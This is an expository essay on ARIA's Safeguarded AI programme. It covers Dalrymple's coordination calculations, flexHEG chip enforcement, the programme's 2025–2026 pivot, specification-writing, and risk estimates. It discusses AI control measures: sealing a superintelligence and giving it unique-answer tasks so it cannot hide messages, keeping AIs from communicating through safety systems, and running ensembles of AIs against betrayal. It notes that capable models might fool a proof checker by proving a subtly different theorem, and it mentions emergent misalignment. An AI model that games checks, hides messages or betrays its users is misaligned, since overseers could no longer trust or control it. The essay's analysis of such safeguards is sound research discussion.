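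Dalrymple reasons that a temporary loss matters less than it seems. Suppose verified systems deliver a fraction α₀ of the full value for T years, and AI delivers all of it afterwards. If income a year from now is worth γ times the same income today, the fraction of the total value that remains is α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ. His hoped-for case is 16.9% of the value for ten years. At the interest rate he uses, 5.33%, γ¹⁰ is about 0.6, so about 66% remains. His minimum targets, 5% and 15 years, leave about 49%. The prevailing view, as he saw it, was 3% for 30 years, which leaves about 23%.

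In the hoped-for case, two rival developers are in a stag hunt, where each does best by choosing the safe path as long as the other does too. If the wait is longer, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Which game they are in also depends on how likely unconstrained AI is to cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple defends 50% as the "least confident" estimate, but developers who consider the risk much smaller would still be in the prisoner's dilemma. None of these figures are measurements. The calculation gives people who already fear a catastrophe a reason to accept slower progress, but it gives little reason to a company that doesn't.

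### flexHEG: enforcing an agreement on the chip

Even in a stag hunt, developers need to know that their rivals are keeping the agreement. The longest segment of the interview, about 32 of its 100 minutes, covers flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). FlexHEG is a secure mechanism on AI chips that enforces agreed rules about what the chips may compute.

In *flexHEG*, a talk published a month after the interview, Dalrymple (2025) explained why he thinks verified software needs such hardware. He thinks a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 2013 and 2017 showed that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. He expects AI to make this much cheaper, so that in software "the defender just wins". But a proof about a program assumes that the chip runs the program correctly, and someone with physical access to the chip may be able to interfere with it.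 Even a perfect gatekeeper is useless if the machine's owner can alter the machine to run the AI without the gatekeeper. Dalrymple is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against such attacks.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study that ARIA commissioned, describes the design's two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors what the AI chip is doing and checks it against the rules. A "secure enclosure" protects both the processor and the chip from tampering. If the aim is only to verify what a developer has done, the enclosure only needs to reveal tampering afterwards. To guarantee what a developer will do in future, it must also permanently disable the chip before an intruder can get round the rules. The chips also need encrypted connections with one another so that the rules can cover a computation running on thousands of them.

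Omohundro's scheme also relies on tamper-proof chips, but flexHEG adds a division of rights between the chip's owner and an outside authority. The authority can prevent certain computations, but it can't secretly read the owner's data or alter the results. It must disclose its rules, and it can update them about every ten minutes, for example in an emergency. A group of countries could control the updates jointly, admit new members later and permanently give up the power to impose certain rules. The mechanism should also work on a computer that receives data but can't send any out, so that a dangerous AI can't communicate through the safety system.

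Suppose the agreed rule requires every AI model trained above a certain scale to pass a safety evaluation. The guarantee processors on the developer's chips would detect a training run above that scale and keep the resulting model encrypted. They would then run the evaluation and release the model only if it passed. The developer wouldn't have to show the model to a rival or an inspector. Dalrymple also suggests a worldwide limit on advanced AI agents, with perhaps 50,000 tradable permits, like the taxi licences some cities issue.

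These protections partly address the concern about concentrated power raised by Omohundro's scheme. Secret surveillance would be much harder, and a promise never to ban a certain use could be irrevocable. But whoever controls the updates still decides which computations may run. The chips also can't improve the evaluations, so if an evaluation misses a dangerous ability, flexHEG will still release the model, as the rule requires.

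Dalrymple argues that the design is feasible because physical effects are local, so designers should be able to list every way information could leave a closed box and block each one. The list is a model of the world, and if it is incomplete, the guarantee fails in the same way as the proof about the grid. He divides the design into six smaller problems and acknowledges that they are "still not all completely solved".

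Petrie and Aarne name four projects for future work, which cover most of the system: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of the computations that make up a job, and automated checking of the rules. As a rough guess, they would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances and up to 20% with high-level political support. False alarms would also have to be rare, because each one could interrupt expensive work.

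Time is the more serious constraint. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because developers may still be using the data centres of the late 2020s when the most powerful AI arrives. Building it into the chips would give the best protection, but they estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips were useless for frontier AI. If manufacturers had begun when the study appeared in April 2025, the change would be complete between early 2029 and 2033. Adding separate parts to existing chips would be faster, and changing their built-in software would be faster still, but both would give weaker protection.

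## Nora Ammann, January 2026: formal guarantees after ARIA changed its programme

On 28 November 2025, less than six weeks before Docker's interview with Ammann came out, ARIA announced that it had dropped the machine learning part of Dalrymple's plan. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the AI abilities that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of these abilities would arrive "soon by default". He told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once.

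The forecast was right about proofs for software. Within a year, Claude had verified properties of 123 libraries. But the cancelled work was also meant to train a grid controller with a certified limit on the risk of a blackout, and those proofs don't show that a general-purpose model can do that. The decision also gave up a safeguard. Dalrymple had wanted this work done under strict security to prevent misuse, but ARIA can't control who gets the same abilities if they come with commercial models.

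The £18 million went to the programme's mathematical tools instead. ARIA will release them as open source, and Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would also train models with them, since a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. By July 2026 he was more cautious, telling The Cognitive Revolution that more capable models would probably find ways round even a proof checker, for instance by proving a theorem subtly different from the intended one.

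### Domination and chaos

The Future of Life Institute's chapter list places the twelve minutes on formal specifications between a chapter on overseeing AI agents and one on resilience. Ammann connects these subjects in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026), an essay she wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. The essay describes two ways the arrival of powerful AI could end badly. In the first, domination, an AI or a small group gets so far ahead that it can impose its will on everyone else. In the second, which the essay calls "competitive erosion" and the interview's title calls chaos, competition forces everyone to give up whatever doesn't help them win, even though nobody takes over. People might hand more and more control to AI because each step makes sense by itself and no group is strong enough to stop.

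An obvious way to end the race is to put all advanced AI into a single project, but whoever ran the project could then dominate everyone else. Ammann instead proposes a coalition of people and AI systems that make agreements from which some gain and nobody loses. Many such agreements fail today because it costs too much to negotiate them and check that everyone complies. Suppose a supplier's AI could save a hospital £50,000 a year by managing its stock, but the hospital must be sure that the software never reads patient records. Needing an £80,000 audit would rule out the deal, but both sides could gain if the supplier provided a proof that the hospital could check for a few pounds.

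Formal methods also help make infrastructure resilient. Ammann wants the coalition to pay for verifiably secure code, verified control systems and screening of DNA orders, which markets undersupply. Attacks would then take more resources, making domination less attractive. If defence takes few enough resources, the coalition also has some left for health, beauty and other things that competition might otherwise eliminate.

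The plan assumes that AI will advance gradually and that defence can keep up with attack. Ammann calls the second assumption her best guess and concedes that if it is false, "there may not be much anyone can do". One of her reasons is that powerful AIs would rather use the vast uncontested resources of space than fight over the Earth. In the discussion under *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a reader objected that algae take whatever territory they can get, contested or open. A better argument in the same discussion draws on the work of the technology theorist Eric Drexler. If a country can prove that what it is building is useful only for defence, it can build a great deal without alarming its rivals, and so may stay safe even where attack is cheaper. This would work best for products with a narrow use, such as protective masks. Where an attack is so cheap that no defence is practical,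 the alternatives are mutual restraint or central control, and central control brings back the risk of domination.

### What the fleets of AI agents are to produce

Dalrymple announced his departure from ARIA in April 2026, and Ammann took over as programme director. In May she wrote *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0*. Its premise is that AI agents can now produce more in an hour than a human team once programmed in months, while people's ability to check the results lags behind. The programme is therefore building tools that let many AI agents working in parallel produce work that comes with proofs, including programs, chip designs, cryptographic components, control systems and scientific models.

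| | First thesis (2024) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI abilities | A dedicated team under strict security | Frontier models from AI companies |
| Main subject of the proofs | An AI controller and its actions | Whatever the AI agents produce |
| First applications | Physical systems, such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity |
| Route to a safer world | Developers agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Infrastructure becomes harder to attack |

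The last row reflects a second reason for the change, which is that Ammann thought international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme still includes a controller with a monitor and a backup among its later applications, but it no longer relies on every developer adopting that design.

Dalrymple's leading example of the new approach was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. A firewall might come with a proof that no command reaches a power station without a valid digital signature from the control room. The world model then has to describe the firewall's software, its processor and the network protocol, but not the electricity grid. This smaller model avoids much of the dispute about world models, but the guarantee also covers less, because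 someone who steals the control room's key can still shut down the power station.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes how the agency plans to test such products. Teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles and state which attacks their proofs cover, and then a separate red team attacks each system. The red team is a valuable addition because it can look for false assumptions behind the proofs. In the DARPA project that Dalrymple often cites, verified components had already withstood such attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

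None of this guarantees that an AI agent will behave safely when it acts directly in the world. Even producing verified software depends partly on how the agents behave, because they may help write the specification as well as the proof. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Who writes the specification, and how far the model must reach

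As AI takes over the work of proving, people mainly have to trust the specification and the assumptions behind it. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann said she wanted both the specification and the acceptable level of risk to be collective decisions. An explicit specification gives the public something definite to debate, whereas now a research team may simply conclude that its system seems safe enough. The host, Nathan Labenz, raised the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car can't avoid hitting someone. Ben Goldhaber, who was interviewed with Ammann and also co-wrote Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, replied that society would have to decide whom the car hits and write that into the specification.

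Labenz also asked how people could write such a large document. Ammann pointed to existing democratic institutions and to Taiwan's experiments with online deliberation, which AI might help extend to many more people. She warned against simply adding up fixed preferences, because people may change their minds after talking to their neighbours. Version 2.0 includes research on these questions. One part of the programme develops software that shows people unusual cases and hidden assumptions in a draft specification. Another studies how groups with different interests can agree on acceptable risks.

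This is a plan for finding an answer, and the difficulty will vary greatly between applications. The owner of a firewall can write most of its specification. For an electricity grid, one draft specification might minimise total blackout hours, while another might protect hospitals but allow longer blackouts in villages. A proof can show that a controller meets either draft, but not which draft to adopt. Most people also can't read a formula, so public control depends on the software that the programme is still developing.

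Ammann said in 2024 that engineers should build a world model of one domain, such as a power grid, and treat its interactions with everything outside as uncertain. The framework was not meant to produce a verified chatbot. Goldhaber was more ambitious and hoped to start with manageable domains and gradually extend the models to others, perhaps eventually including conversation. Ammann acknowledged that caution can make a system too restrictive. For example, a DNA screening system with a very crude model of toxicity could never establish that a sequence is safe, so it would block all of them. For fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, version 2.0 suggests the more modest goal of verifying that a model is consistent rather than correct.

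Dalrymple gave a fuller answer in July 2026. He said a world model only has to support proofs of statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", and that people wrongly imagine it as a simulator that must predict the weather 15 years ahead. He expects a superintelligent AI's designs and proofs to be incomprehensibly long, but the scientific laws they rest on are short. Thousands of scientists, or hundreds of thousands, could therefore audit the assumptions with AI's help. A neural network could still do much of the calculation, because it is often hard to solve an equation but easy to measure how far a proposed solution is from satisfying it.

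This is a good answer for physics, but a proof about a particular grid also needs facts that don't follow from any short law, such as which houses have solar panels and how their owners will behave in a heatwave. These facts far outnumber the laws, and they keep changing.

### Why Dalrymple gave up on a global agreement

Dalrymple said that in all his work from 2022 to 2025, he assumed that developers would eventually coordinate. Under this assumption, researchers would find a safe way to use AI, and every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt it. He no longer considers this feasible, for two reasons.

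One obstacle to an agreement to slow down is China's effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. China's leaders have reason to think the effort will succeed, even if it eventually fails, and this makes an agreement less attractive to them. The other obstacle is that the danger now looks too small. He thinks agreement would be easy if everyone believed that advanced AI had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. As developers come to trust their own systems, they worry more about a rival secretly breaking the agreement. In terms of his 2024 calculation, the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks a major accident could change this, and he still considers a US–China agreement against misuse feasible, such as one that keeps dangerous abilities out of publicly available models.

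Dalrymple still has confidence in the mathematics. If the world did coordinate, he thinks people could keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer and give it only problems with a single correct answer. To design a mask, for example, it would receive requirements for cost, weight and filtration, followed by perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. It would have to prove that only one design is best, which would prevent it from hiding a message in the design. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI had earlier hoped to reduce that danger through training. He estimates that such tasks generate 5–12% of GDP, far less than unrestricted AI could offer.

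In 2022, he predicted that the whole approach would take five to ten years. He now thinks that is too late to prevent dangerous AI, but he still expects useful tools by the end of 2027. He considers secure software the most urgent use because he thinks it is fundamentally possible to defend against cyberattacks. For biological threats, he suggests verifying that an automated factory can make only masks, which is much easier than proving that a genetic sequence is harmless. He also expects well-behaved AIs to join forces against rogue ones, but thinks they can do so only if they can prove things to one another.

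### Why he puts the risk under 5%

Dalrymple put the risk of catastrophe at over 70% in 2022 and now puts it below 5%, mainly because of the character of recent AI models, not because of verification. Labenz had asked Ammann in 2024 whether Claude 3 might already be more ethical than any specification people could write. She replied that being "a good friend" was the wrong quality to look for in a system that controls a dam or nuclear plant, because it gives no quantitative guarantee about how the system will behave in unfamiliar situations.

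Dalrymple believes there are moral truths and that a sufficiently intelligent system will tend to discover them. For years he questioned each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise, and in 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the first to impress him. He also cites experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to praise Hitler. He infers that good and bad traits are linked inside a model, so training it in one virtue should strengthen others. A badly misaligned model's problems should also show up in ordinary use and hurt its sales, which gives companies a reason to correct it.

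The experiments are evidence that traits are linked, but they don't show that every dangerous model will show detectable signs of danger. Dalrymple admits that his conversations with the models are evidence he can't pass on, and says listeners should not adopt his view just because he is convinced.

Labenz suggested that a future AI might do months of work with a one in a thousand chance of betraying its user. Dalrymple accepted this as plausible and proposed using groups of AIs. If each of 20 AIs has a one in a thousand chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will almost never defect on the same day. This holds only if their failures are independent. If all 20 share a flaw that makes them defect on the same days, the group is no safer than one AI, and the chance of at least one betrayal within a year is about 31%. Dalrymple therefore wants the AIs to have different instructions and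 preferably to come from different companies.

The remaining 5% consists of five risks of about 1% each:

- He is wrong about AI becoming wise.
- Solar farms displace the farmland that people need.
- Someone uses AI to create a devastating pandemic.
- A country starts a war because it overestimates its military AI.
- Two powerful but violent coalitions fight each other.

He separately gives a 20–30% chance to a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power, which he doesn't count as a catastrophe. He also thinks biological humans will inevitably lose all their power to AI over time, and that this isn't necessarily bad. Ammann's essay gives that gradual loss of control as an example of competitive erosion, one of the two outcomes she most wants to avoid, so his figure for catastrophe leaves out much of what worries her.
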